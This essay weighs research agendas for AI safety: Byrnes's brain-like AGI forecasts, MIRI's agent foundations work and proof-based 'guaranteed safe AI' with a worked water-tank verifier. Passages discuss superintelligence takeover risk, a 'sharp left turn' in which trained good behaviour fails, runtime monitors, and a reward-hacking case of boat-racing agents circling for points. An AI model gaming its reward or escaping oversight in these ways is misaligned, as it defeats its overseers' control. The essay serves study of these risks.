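Byrnes treats the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, as an existence proof, meaning an example that shows something is possible without showing how to build it. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that together run one fairly uniform learning algorithm starting from random settings. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could see, talk and invent new sciences. Since nobody has such a program, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

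For readers who doubt that the cortex is the important part, Byrnes makes the same argument about the whole brain. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which must specify the rest of the body too, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet one brain design produced farming, science and rockets, so he thinks it must be fairly simple. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* also uses the size of the genome, but to argue that people learn most of their abilities. The genome has 3 billion base pairs and an adult brain has 100 trillion synapses, or about 33,000 for each base pair.

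The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that the cortex works differently from a language model. Several readers of Byrnes's 2025 essay on the subject raised this problem. One cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The same reader observed that several newer architectures match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a limit. Another reader replied that the limit might apply to the whole approach.

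A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex and language models do roughly the same job of building a predictive model of the world. On this view, language models lack the older structures beneath the cortex, and AGI will be a language model with extra parts, so much of mainstream alignment work would still apply. Nobody knows the cortex's algorithm, so comparing it with a language model's can't settle the question.

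### Why he doubts language models

Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026), the January revision of his main essay series, he wrote that existing models fell "wildly, comically short". He believes language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which lets them gain abilities quickly but keeps them close to what people already know.

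Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. Byrnes says that a language model would not do this if its training data contained no grammatical language. One reader countered with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which simulated agents started without a language and developed symbols with shared meanings. Those agents were not learning to imitate text, so the experiment is weak evidence against Byrnes's claim about language models.

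His full reasons are not public. In 2023 he said that he had ideas about what powerful AI requires but preferred not to spread them, because if they were right they might help somebody build it sooner. He has since published parts of the case, including the argument about imitation. The secrecy is consistent with his fears, but it means outsiders cannot check a central premise, whereas Rosenblatt's critics could read his list of fifteen open problems.

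In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the 2023 essay regretting the word "plateau". He pointed out that each version of the chess program Stockfish crushes the one before, yet no version is going to take over the world. He thinks language models may likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that matter. This claim is clearer than the original wording but harder to refute, because it is compatible with progress on any one skill. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving soon. It reports that current models already carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight. Judging by the trends alone, Byrnes is probably wrong.

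### "Someone would have found it already"

Companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better AI, so they ought to have found a much better method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases and baseball bats are weak examples, since nobody was spending billions on improving them. He admits that chain reactions had to wait for advances in nuclear physics, but suggests that a missing piece of understanding could be delaying the next kind of AI in the same way.

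Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize. He doubts that billions of dollars would have guaranteed a proof, and adds that a proof may be short and elegant even if it takes a very long time to find. This example answers the objection, but it also suggests that the missing idea in AI could take another century to arrive, whereas Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in roughly 5 to 25 years. His best example is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Statisticians were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

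Byrnes does not use these cases to estimate how often such discoveries happen, and he says his strongest argument is the cortex.

Byrnes uses the history of neural networks to make a point about speed. In March 2025, someone reporting on a materials science conference argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI could not transform the field without visible early signs. Byrnes replied that thirteen years earlier "deep learning was a backwater" and that seven years earlier large language models had not existed. He imagined someone in 2000 reasoning that, ten years before AI reached superhuman scores on professional exams, enthusiasts would surely have systems that could pass a school science test. That person would have been wrong, since no AI passed an eighth-grade science test until 2019. Byrnes also appealed to deep learning's past obscurity in his 2025 essay. Both times he claimed only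 that an obscure technique can take over a field within ten or twenty years, which the history supports. He did not argue that brain-like AGI is a good bet because neural networks were once neglected too.

### How late the warning would come

Byrnes also claims that the next kind of AI will look irrelevant until shortly before it is dangerous. He estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work and no more than about two years. He says the forecasting report *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for a similar gap. Language models became useful early because they imitate people. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes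 likewise expects most of the hard work on a brain-like system to come before it does anything impressive.

Neural networks are a poor precedent for a short gap between a new method showing promise and AGI. They had commercial uses well before the 2012 ImageNet contest, and GPT-4, which Byrnes does not count as AGI, came eleven years after it. Anyone watching the field had years of warning. Byrnes replies that the next change could be faster because the chips, data centres and specialists are already in place. He adds that his point would hold even if the gap were 10 or 25 years. There would still be reason to plan ahead, but the case for doing the safety work now is much stronger if the gap is short. With ten years' warning, a funder could reasonably wait until the new method showed promise.

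The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued for a smoother path. An AI weaker than a person in some respects could make up for it with speed, scale and the ability to copy itself, so useful systems would appear well before human-level ones. Byrnes answers that a smooth path requires an obstacle that is slow to remove and that lets a system become impressive but not superintelligent. He can't think of one, but that is weak evidence about a machine nobody has designed. One reader also complained that Byrnes's claim of a sudden breakthrough by a small, little-noticed group rested only on intuition.

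### What he shares with the connectionists

Rosenblatt also reasoned from the brain when he designed the perceptron. Byrnes believes the cortex learns from scratch, meaning it starts out knowing almost nothing and acquires its abilities during life. His January revision lists the connectionist neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who agree about the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides disagree, believing that evolution equipped the brain with specialised modules. Byrnes agrees that some of the brain is innate, but thinks this is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he believes supply basic drives such as hunger and the wish for company.

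The human brain was as good an existence proof for the connectionists in 1969 as it is now, but it did not help Widrow or Rosen train a second layer of connections. Backpropagation came from calculus, and nobody has shown that real neurons use it in the form that computers do. In one famous case, the discovery went from AI to neuroscience. According to Transformer, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning mathematically in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it. DeepMind's early research drew heavily on neuroscience, but language models built on the transformer overtook it commercially.

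The brain was thus a good guide to the general direction but not to the details. If the next kind of AI follows the same pattern, it will probably resemble the brain only loosely. Byrnes's safety work could still apply. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he said that it made little difference to safety whether the system used deep networks, because his subject is model-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to choose actions that will earn it reward.

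Some critics object that the success of neural networks came from computing power rather than insights into the brain. Byrnes answers that brain-like AGI would also be a general learning algorithm that exploits computing power, and that the success of one such algorithm doesn't rule out others.

### Preparing for something he hopes nobody builds

Unlike Rosenblatt and Hinton, who wanted neural networks to work, Byrnes hopes that the people trying to copy the cortex will fail, at least until someone knows how to make the result safe. He asks AI researchers not to publish ideas that would help, and he considers inventing the next kind of AI "part of the problem". His own research is about the reward function, the part of the program that determines what the AI finds rewarding. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem play this role in people, and that even compassion and the wish for justice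 come from them. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program. He says that if its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice on its own.

Nobody knows what reward function would make a brain-like AI care about people. Byrnes's priorities are to study how to design reward functions and to work out how human social instincts arise, neither of which involves discovering how the cortex learns.

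Others with no stake in his agenda share some of the concern. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". He argues that language models absorb roughly normal human values from their training text, while a system that learns only from its own rewards does not. In an early OpenAI experiment, for example, AI agents playing a boat-racing game earned points by driving in circles and never finished the race.

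Byrnes argues that brain-like AI needs its own alignment agenda, and gives two main reasons to think mainstream methods would not work on it. First, he says, language models are fairly obedient because they imitate people, and a brain-like AI would not learn that way. Second, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, might help, but a brain-like AI would keep learning as it ran, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to look again. A less careful competitor could leave its own system running. These arguments are reasonable, but they assume that the new AI will not be a language model with extra parts.

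Byrnes's safety work will be useful only if other people build the kind of AI he expects, the work applies to what they build, and they use it. The arrival of brain-like AGI would confirm his forecast, but the safety research could still turn out to be useless. On his timetable, brain-like AGI would arrive within about two years of superintelligence. Neural network researchers could wait for ImageNet to vindicate them, but by the time Byrnes had comparable proof, it might be too late to act on it.

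His answer is contingency planning. He admits that he could be wrong and says he doesn't want to discourage people from preparing for superintelligent language models. He complains about what he calls the reverse of Pascal's wager, in which people ignore a danger because there is some chance that it won't happen. The fact that "there's no guarantee" a house will burn down is a bad reason to leave a heater next to the curtains. He asks readers for preparation and a fair hearing more than for money, but his argument also supports funding, since a reader who thinks he is probably wrong might still want a few people working on the problem.

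Kitcher's formula gives an idea of how many researchers should work on brain-like AI. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the first dangerous AI is brain-like and a 95 per cent chance that it is a language model. If 100 safety researchers are equally productive on either problem, with the same k of 0.05 as before, the best division puts 79 on language models and 21 on brain-like AI. But it is probably harder to make progress on a machine that doesn't exist. If k for brain-like AI is only a tenth as large, the best division puts nobody on it. A sceptical funder therefore has to ask how much anyone can learn now, as well as how likely Byrnes is to be right. Byrnes answers that researchers can already study brains. This is plausible for human social instincts but less convincing for engineering details that depend on an undiscovered algorithm.

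### How much computing power it would need

Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than their early supporters had. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to need much less than today's. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is about 2 × 10²². Another reader's rough estimate for a human lifetime of thinking was higher, at 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025.

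Memory is the harder problem. One critic noted that if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needed one byte, the system would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. In 2023 Byrnes guessed that the brain stores no more than one graphics processor can, and said that it almost certainly stores less than a thousand could. A thousand processors is still a small fraction of a modern data centre, so his broader conclusion could hold even if one gaming card were not enough.

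If Byrnes is right about computing power, the next breakthrough will depend mostly on an idea, and small groups anywhere could pursue it. He thinks tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once the method was known, which would make it very hard to regulate. The neural-network precedent doesn't support this part of his case, because Hinton's team needed graphics processors and a huge dataset to show that a decades-old method worked.

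### Investment in alternatives

Companies developing alternatives to language models are no longer short of money. Transformer reports that World Labs raised $1 billion in 2026 and that AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised more than $1 billion. Ineffable Intelligence, started by David Silver of DeepMind, also raised more than $1 billion in April. Odyssey raised $310 million and Unreasonable Labs $13.5 million, bringing the total for the five to over $3.3 billion. This is small compared with spending on language models, but far more than perceptron researchers had in the 1970s.

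Some of this money is going to AI unlike the kind Byrnes has in mind. World Labs and Odyssey build world models, which simulate environments, and Odyssey's chief executive compares the current ones to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He and his competitors need far more data, so they are following the path of neural networks rather than the shortcut Byrnes expects, which would need few resources. Unreasonable Labs combines language models with symbolic reasoning. It advertised its system's design for a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet modelled on a butterfly wing, but Claude produced something similar when two journalists from Transformer gave it the same problem.

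LeCun's plan is closer to Byrnes's scenario, since it combines a loosely brain-inspired world model with a system that acts and learns from the results. Silver's is closer still in one important respect, because he wants an AI that learns from its own experience without imitating human data. Neither company has a product that would show whether its approach works, and investors' enthusiasm does not show this either. AMI's chief executive predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

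The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the largest AI companies won't risk much on alternatives while larger language models keep improving, but will try existing ideas if progress stalls. He expects progress to then resume at about the same rate, without the sudden jump that Byrnes fears. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought the companies were already pursuing every available route. Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures, which partly supports the commenter. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says there is roughly an even chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas.

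This money pays for building the AI, not for making it safe. If Byrnes's rough figure of 95 per cent is anywhere near right, few safety researchers are preparing for these systems. New funding for neural networks was a sign that their long neglect was ending. For Byrnes, new funding for companies like Silver's makes the danger he is preparing for more likely and may leave less time to prepare, which strengthens the case for funding his side of the work.

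## Agent foundations and the case for theory before its use is visible

Byrnes can at least study brains, but the agents that most worry researchers in agent foundations do not exist yet. These researchers count as an agent anything that models its surroundings and acts to bring about particular outcomes. One of their main questions is when a system that can rewrite its own code will keep its original goal. For years the field was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which made this research its focus in 2013.

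### What logical induction proves

An AI that redesigns itself has to form beliefs about programs it has no time to run, including its own successor. Ordinary probability theory does not cover this case, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. For example, if a particular digit of pi is too far out to compute, a probability of one in ten that it is a 7 seems sensible. But logic already fixes the digit, so the textbook answer is either 0 or 1.

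In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. It works like a betting market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A separate program settles the bets by proving theorems one after another. The prices meet the method's standard if no trader using a strategy that is reasonably fast to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

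Suppose the market keeps charging 50 cents for sentences that follow a simple pattern and are all provable. A trader who notices the pattern can buy one, wait for the proof, take 50 cents in profit and buy another. Her winnings would grow without limit, so a market that passes the test must eventually price new sentences of this kind close to $1, even when their proofs are far off.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Their program pools all the possible traders into one large trader and gives each a budget. On day n it finds prices at which the pool can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1, the pool never gains more than a dollar in total. This limit on the traders' gains ensures, among other things, that the prices settle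 into a consistent set of probabilities and that the market's predictions of its own future prices become accurate.

The theorem is sound and surprising, but it is far from being a safety technique. The program is far too slow to use, and the proof doesn't show how long the prices take to become good. Rosenblatt's theorem about perceptrons also guaranteed success only after an unspecified number of steps, but he could run his procedure on the Mark I and watch it learn. Logical induction also deals only with belief, so an AI with excellent beliefs could still have terrible goals.

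### What would settle the question of natural abstractions

To make an AI care about something, such as human welfare or diamonds, people need to find that concept inside the AI. This would be much easier if capable minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is that they do, because the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful than others.

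The full description X of a box of gas lists the position and speed of every molecule. For someone across the room who cares about a distant effect Y, such as whether the box warms the air nearby, a few numbers like temperature and pressure do almost as well as the full list. A summary f(X) is good if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). Statisticians have long known that, for any fixed X and Y, all the smallest summaries that pass this test carry the same information. The uncertain part of the hypothesis is that minds with different senses and purposes will care about roughly the same Y.

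Good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis would come from systems with different designs and different training data that developed concepts which translate cleanly into one another. The evidence would be stronger if the mathematics predicted those concepts before anyone looked inside the systems. Agreement between two language models is weak evidence, because both learned from human text and could have copied human concepts from it. Two systems that predicted the world equally well using concepts that did not translate would be serious evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis could also hold for concepts like "tree" but fail for those like "what this person would want", where alignment needs it most.

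In MIRI's July 2024 newsletter, Wentworth guesses that this is a central difference between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He thought Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to be unlike human ones. Yudkowsky replied that he expects them to be similar in the parts of an AI that predict things. Even if that is right, the concepts an AI uses to choose what to do could still be alien. Wentworth has warned that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that it is losing touch with reality.

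### The hard part of the problem

In 2022 Nate Soares, then running MIRI, used a review of about a dozen research plans to explain why people should work on this when there are real AI systems to make safer. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced a species that invented birth control.

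For each plan, Soares asked whether it would help after such a turn. He argued that training an AI to be truthful would not, because nobody knows how to make truthfulness last. He thought that even building an AI that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond would be an enormous advance, though diamond is a far simpler idea than truth. He liked interpretability research but thought its current aims were too modest. He said the field was like one with many contingency plans and no Plan A, and predicted "death by problem not assailed."

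Wentworth's agenda was one of the few Soares praised. Soares didn't believe its key hypothesis and expected the agenda to fail, but he said that success would solve a big part of the problem. He would start to like the odds if there were a hundred fairly unrelated agendas of this quality, but he found only a handful of people working on such agendas. AE Studio also argues for trying many approaches, though Soares has a stricter standard for which ones count.

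His argument depends heavily on the sharp left turn. If abilities and good behaviour improve together, the plans he dismissed may be good. He also says his view predicts little advance evidence beyond what people already have, so ordinary progress with language models could hardly change his mind. This is consistent, but it makes his position hard to test. The review is also a little unfair, as he admits, because he argued mostly with imagined versions of his colleagues.

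Some supporters of theory do value interpretability and other work on current models, and accept that it may succeed where their own research arrives too late.

### Whether evidence from today's AI transfers

Thane Ruthenis made a related case in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). The classic worries about AI came from thinking about humans, who plan, deceive and fight over small differences in values. Ruthenis agreed with researchers who had pointed out that language models showed no sign of secret plotting, and concluded that the worries were about a different kind of system. Studying language models to learn about AGI would be like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a moral philosophy debate with a human.

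He expected that companies would eventually remove whatever was holding language models back, and that doing so would also remove what made them safe. He particularly feared that a developer would correctly conclude that language models were harmless, then make a small design change and forget to check whether the conclusion still held.

One critic replied that careful experiments on current models could teach researchers a good deal about alignment. The critic also saw around a 15 per cent chance that an AI would become able to automate research while still doing all its complicated planning in written notes that people could read. Another reader put the chance much higher. Ruthenis conceded that his title may have been too strong, but stood by his main point.

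He wrote that language models could grow a thousand times larger without developing agency, and that they would never do anything really interesting. The long unsupervised tasks that Transformer reported count against this forecast. If language models are becoming agents, experiments on them are experiments on agents, and the case for ignoring them gets weaker. He is still right that evidence about one kind of system may not apply to another, but people now have to argue this case by case.

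### Cheap work for people who would not do anything else

Supporters also argue that a mathematician needs a salary but no data centre, that many people who are good at this kind of mathematics would be mediocre machine learning engineers, and that safety work on language models does not need every available dollar. If all this is true, funding a theorist takes very little away from mainstream work. In Kitcher's example of the chemists, by contrast, every chemist working on the less promising approach was one fewer working on the more promising one.

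How true this is depends on the person. At least one theorist, Stuart Armstrong, moved to experiments on image classifiers after years of theoretical alignment research. He told Soares that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful but had "(temporarily?) run their course", and that experiments would now lead to better theory.

Supporters sometimes add that mathematics is safe because it is unlikely to help anyone build a more powerful AI. But in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argued that understanding an AI well enough to aim it would also reveal ways to make it more capable, and would probably reveal those first. Logical induction is too slow to raise this concern, but a successful theory of agency might.

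### The precedents that theorists choose

Defenders of agent foundations cite precedents other than the neglect of neural networks. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends working without experiments and compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what any computer could and could not do, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. Altair adds that programming languages existed before the machines to run them, and that much of the theory of quantum computing came before quantum computers. He also cites cosmologists, who cannot experiment on the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got the first chain reactions and bombs mostly right the first time.

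A reader who defended him added information theory, Einstein's thought experiments, and two results on the physics of information by Leo Szilard and Rolf Landauer. Yudkowsky made his comparison with rocketry, in a 2018 dialogue about engineers who want to fly to the Moon but do not know calculus or the laws of motion. The mathematicians in the story study how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. They do not plan to use a cannon, but nobody can reach the Moon without understanding the answer.

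These cases fit agent foundations better than the example of neural networks does, because neural networks worked before anyone could explain why. LeCun could defend them in 2007 by pointing to their results. Researchers in agent foundations have some theory and no method, so his argument doesn't help them and may count against them. The success of neural networks would also be an awkward precedent for Yudkowsky, who strongly criticised them in 2008.

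Ruthenis came closest to the history of neural networks in a remark about the change from symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), to language models. He wrote that "studying GOFAI algorithms wouldn't shed much light on LLM cognition". He was using the history to show that lessons from one kind of AI may not carry over to the next, and did not claim that neglected ideas tend to be right.

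Information theory is probably the best of these precedents. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a capacity, a rate below which people can send messages with as few errors as they like. He did not show them a practical way to do it, and practical codes that came close to his limit arrived only in the 1990s. Until then, engineers could measure how far their codes fell short of the limit. But Shannon worked for the telephone company and already knew what a channel was, while Altair admits that his own field is still unsure which mathematical objects to study.

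Computability has a similar advantage. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel gave very different definitions of what a procedure can compute, and mathematicians proved that all the definitions agree. This was strong evidence that they had found the right concept, and it required no experiment. Agent foundations has no such agreement on what an agent is. Some in the field are reassured that successive teams at MIRI, with few members in common, were drawn to the same questions. This is weaker evidence, because the teams worked at the same institute and had read many of the same essays. Turing's 1936 paper was about a problem in logic, so Altair is slightly wrong to say that Turing wanted to help people build better computers.

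The other precedents involved more observation, experiment and practical experience than the comparison suggests. Newton could describe an orbiting cannonball because astronomers had spent generations recording the motion of the planets. Cosmologists make observations with telescopes. Enrico Fermi's team built many smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that sustained a chain reaction in 1942. In thermodynamics, commercial steam engines had been in use for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on their efficiency in 1824. Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Physicists were able to check this number experimentally in 2012.

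Soares's use of physics fits badly with Altair's. He thinks an alignment theory will have to work on the first real attempt, and he illustrates the difficulty with Newtonian mechanics, which made superb predictions for two centuries but would send a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light off target. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Similarly, the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one isotope of lithium would behave. Theory can get things right the first time, but usually in conditions close to those where people have already tested it.

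A reader of Soares's essay offered the Wright brothers as a counter-example to doing theory first. Some people tell their story as a lesson in solving steering before adding an engine. The reader pointed out that the brothers spent their time building better gliders, discovered that much of the published theory was wrong, and collected their own data. They solved control once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

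### Selection effects and the missing feedback

In the longest reply to Altair, a reader objected that people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, though most pure mathematics never finds a use. Einstein's confidence in the elegance of his theory is only one example. Computation may also be unusual in having a neat definition, since many other intuitive ideas have proved hard to define. The neural network precedent has the same survivorship problem, and switching to a different precedent doesn't remove it.

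Altair's defender answered that most experiments come to nothing too, and that the few great conceptual successes account for a large share of scientific progress. This repeats the expected-value argument, which is fair for science as a whole. But researchers can usually tell when an experiment has failed. The critic's complaint was that a researcher who never runs an experiment could spend years proving correct theorems about the wrong thing.

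The critic also asked why the theory did not apply to agents that already exist. Humans are intelligent and have goals, at least some of the time, and AI models are easy to test. The critic saw little reason to trust a theory of agency about more powerful systems if it didn't apply to either of these. Altair thinks current models don't display what he is trying to understand, and that a lifetime of dealing with people has already given him the information he needs. He has since said that he isn't avoiding all contact with reality, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match it. After more than three years, though, he doesn't yet have a theory definite enough to check. A theory can be tested on systems unlike the ones it will later be used for, as Newton's laws were tested on planets long before they were used for rockets.

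Agent foundations resembles neural network research in its worst years in that very few people do it and those who stay are committed. Soares counted between three and six people doing the kind of work he had in mind, and guessed that at the pace of the previous decade they would need a century. A commenter on MIRI's strategy put the number who had ever tried an original approach to alignment at 10 to 20. But the connectionists had machines that learned, however poorly, and Widrow's training rule was used in modems while the wider field ignored it. They also had the brain as an example to copy. Agent foundations has no small working version of its goal, and its researchers have not agreed on how to measure progress towards it.

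### MIRI gives up the work

MIRI's leaders have changed their minds several times. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent being would be more moral. He decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then in 2017 moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme. Soares wrote in 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". The agent foundations team carried on at the same size, and the institute did not try to expand it.

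MIRI's 2024 update put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had decided that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed down AI development, and that governments now seemed more willing to listen. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was AGI in nine years. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought that humans should not attempt alignment with their present abilities, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote and argued that research was still what MIRI did best.

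The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered redirecting the team or sponsoring it at arm's length, but decided against both. By December it was warning that a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research. In *Announcing* (June 2026), MIRI introduced StopWatch, a commentary on AI news that also covers subjects like jobs and privacy.

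This is serious evidence against the agenda. Soares co-wrote the logical induction paper, knew the work as well as anyone, and had every reason to want it to succeed. His testimony resembles that of Widrow and Rosen, but Widrow and Rosen gave up because they were stuck, while MIRI's leaders gave up mainly because they thought they were out of time. MIRI's leaders were almost as gloomy about everyone else's alignment research. Still, one staff member wrote that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI went on sponsoring some other alignment research.

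One reader found the decision odd because, if governments did agree to pause AI development, somebody would have to spend the extra time solving the alignment problem, and slow theoretical research would be an obvious way to do that. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was still open to projects that would be useful only if there were a pause, so this project evidently did not meet its standard.

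### Those who carried on

Some supporters came to welcome the split. One had drafted an open letter against it, then concluded that researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organisation with no faith in them. The same supporter hoped to have the theory ready in case AI systems could soon help complete it. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about time, but it assumes that AI would be useful for theory before it was dangerous. Soares expects AI to speed up the building of more powerful AI well before it helps with alignment.

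A commenter on the 2024 update thought the leaders had despaired too early. Late nineteenth-century physicists searched for the ether for decades because they shared a wrong idea about space and time, and Einstein made rapid progress by dropping it. The commenter added that Newton and Darwin had also seemed to be doing something odd on their own until their results came out. On this view, the failure of 10 or 20 people with similar assumptions proves little, and the remedy is more people with different ones. But the examples exaggerate how sudden such progress is. Einstein had decades of puzzling experiments to explain, and Darwin gathered evidence for about twenty years before he published.

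Abram Demski, a member of the disbanded team, kept working on the subject. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that several people inside and outside the institute had advised him to continue roughly the same work. He had been out of work for over a month and had opened a Patreon account so that the public could support him directly. His main project concerns what he calls tiling agents, which, if given the chance to rewrite themselves, produce successors with the same important properties, such as those that make them safe. Demski believes that the obstacle is self-trust, because an agent needs grounds for relying on its future self's judgement.

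Manifund's *Understanding Trust*, a fundraising page for this research, also suggests using tiling to study when people can justifiably trust an AI and whether an AI would choose to interfere with human decisions. These questions are more practical than those the older work usually addressed. Altair now works through Dovetail, a research group that does foundational mathematics on the nature of AI agents, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025). He says the field needs as many people as nuclear physics or cosmology had.

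## The case for safety by mathematical proof

Unlike researchers in agent foundations, researchers in proof-based safety already have a method that works on small systems. For decades engineers have proved that particular programs do what their designers intended. Supporters want to extend such proofs to powerful AI, so that people do not have to rely on tests that may miss something.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of the case for safety by mathematical proof. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the neural network researchers whom CIFAR had supported. In the paper, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description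 of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, assuming that the world model is right, and produces either a proof that others can check or an upper bound on the risk of failure.

The scheme places no conditions on how the AI works, so a company could use a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier approved what it did.

### A tank with two limits

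Suppose the water in a tank must stay between 1 and 3 metres deep. The world model is that people draw off between 0 and 0.3 metres of water each minute, and that the pump adds 0.4 metres a minute when it is on. The specification is that the level, measured every minute, always stays within the two limits. A controller turns the pump on when the level is below 2 metres and off otherwise.

The verifier has to show that if the current level is inside the limits, the next level will be too. Call the current level x. If x is below 2, the pump is on, and the next level lies between x + 0.1 and x + 0.4. Since x is at least 1, the next level is at least 1.1 and less than 2.4. If x is 2 or more, the pump is off, and the next level lies between x − 0.3 and x, so it is at least 1.7 and at most 3. Any tank that starts inside the limits therefore stays there forever under every pattern of demand, which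 no amount of testing could show.

The model gives a range for how much water people will use, and the proof covers everything in that range. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest treating human behaviour the same way, because they doubt that anyone could write a model of people that is both highly accurate and understandable.

Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 0.6 metres a minute. The level falls by 0.2 metres a minute even with the pump running, and a tank that starts at 1.9 metres is below the lower limit after five minutes. The proof is valid, but it assumed the tank would never lose more than 0.3 metres a minute. It also assumed an accurate gauge. If the gauge stuck at 2.5 metres, the controller would leave the pump off until the tank was dry. The specification is also incomplete, since a tank of poisoned water would satisfy it.

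Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple bound to allow for a faulty model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, an ε of one in a million per minute gives about 99.9 per cent over a day but only 59 per cent over a year. An ε of one in a billion gives 99.9 per cent over a year. The value of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which the engineers have to estimate from experience because the proof doesn't establish it.

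They also recommend checking the model while the system runs. In the tank's world model, the level always rises when the pump is on, so a single fall with the pump running would show that the model is wrong. After the pipe burst, a monitor would detect this within a minute and could open a reserve supply with time to spare. The backup matters because switching a system off can be dangerous, as it would be for a car in traffic.

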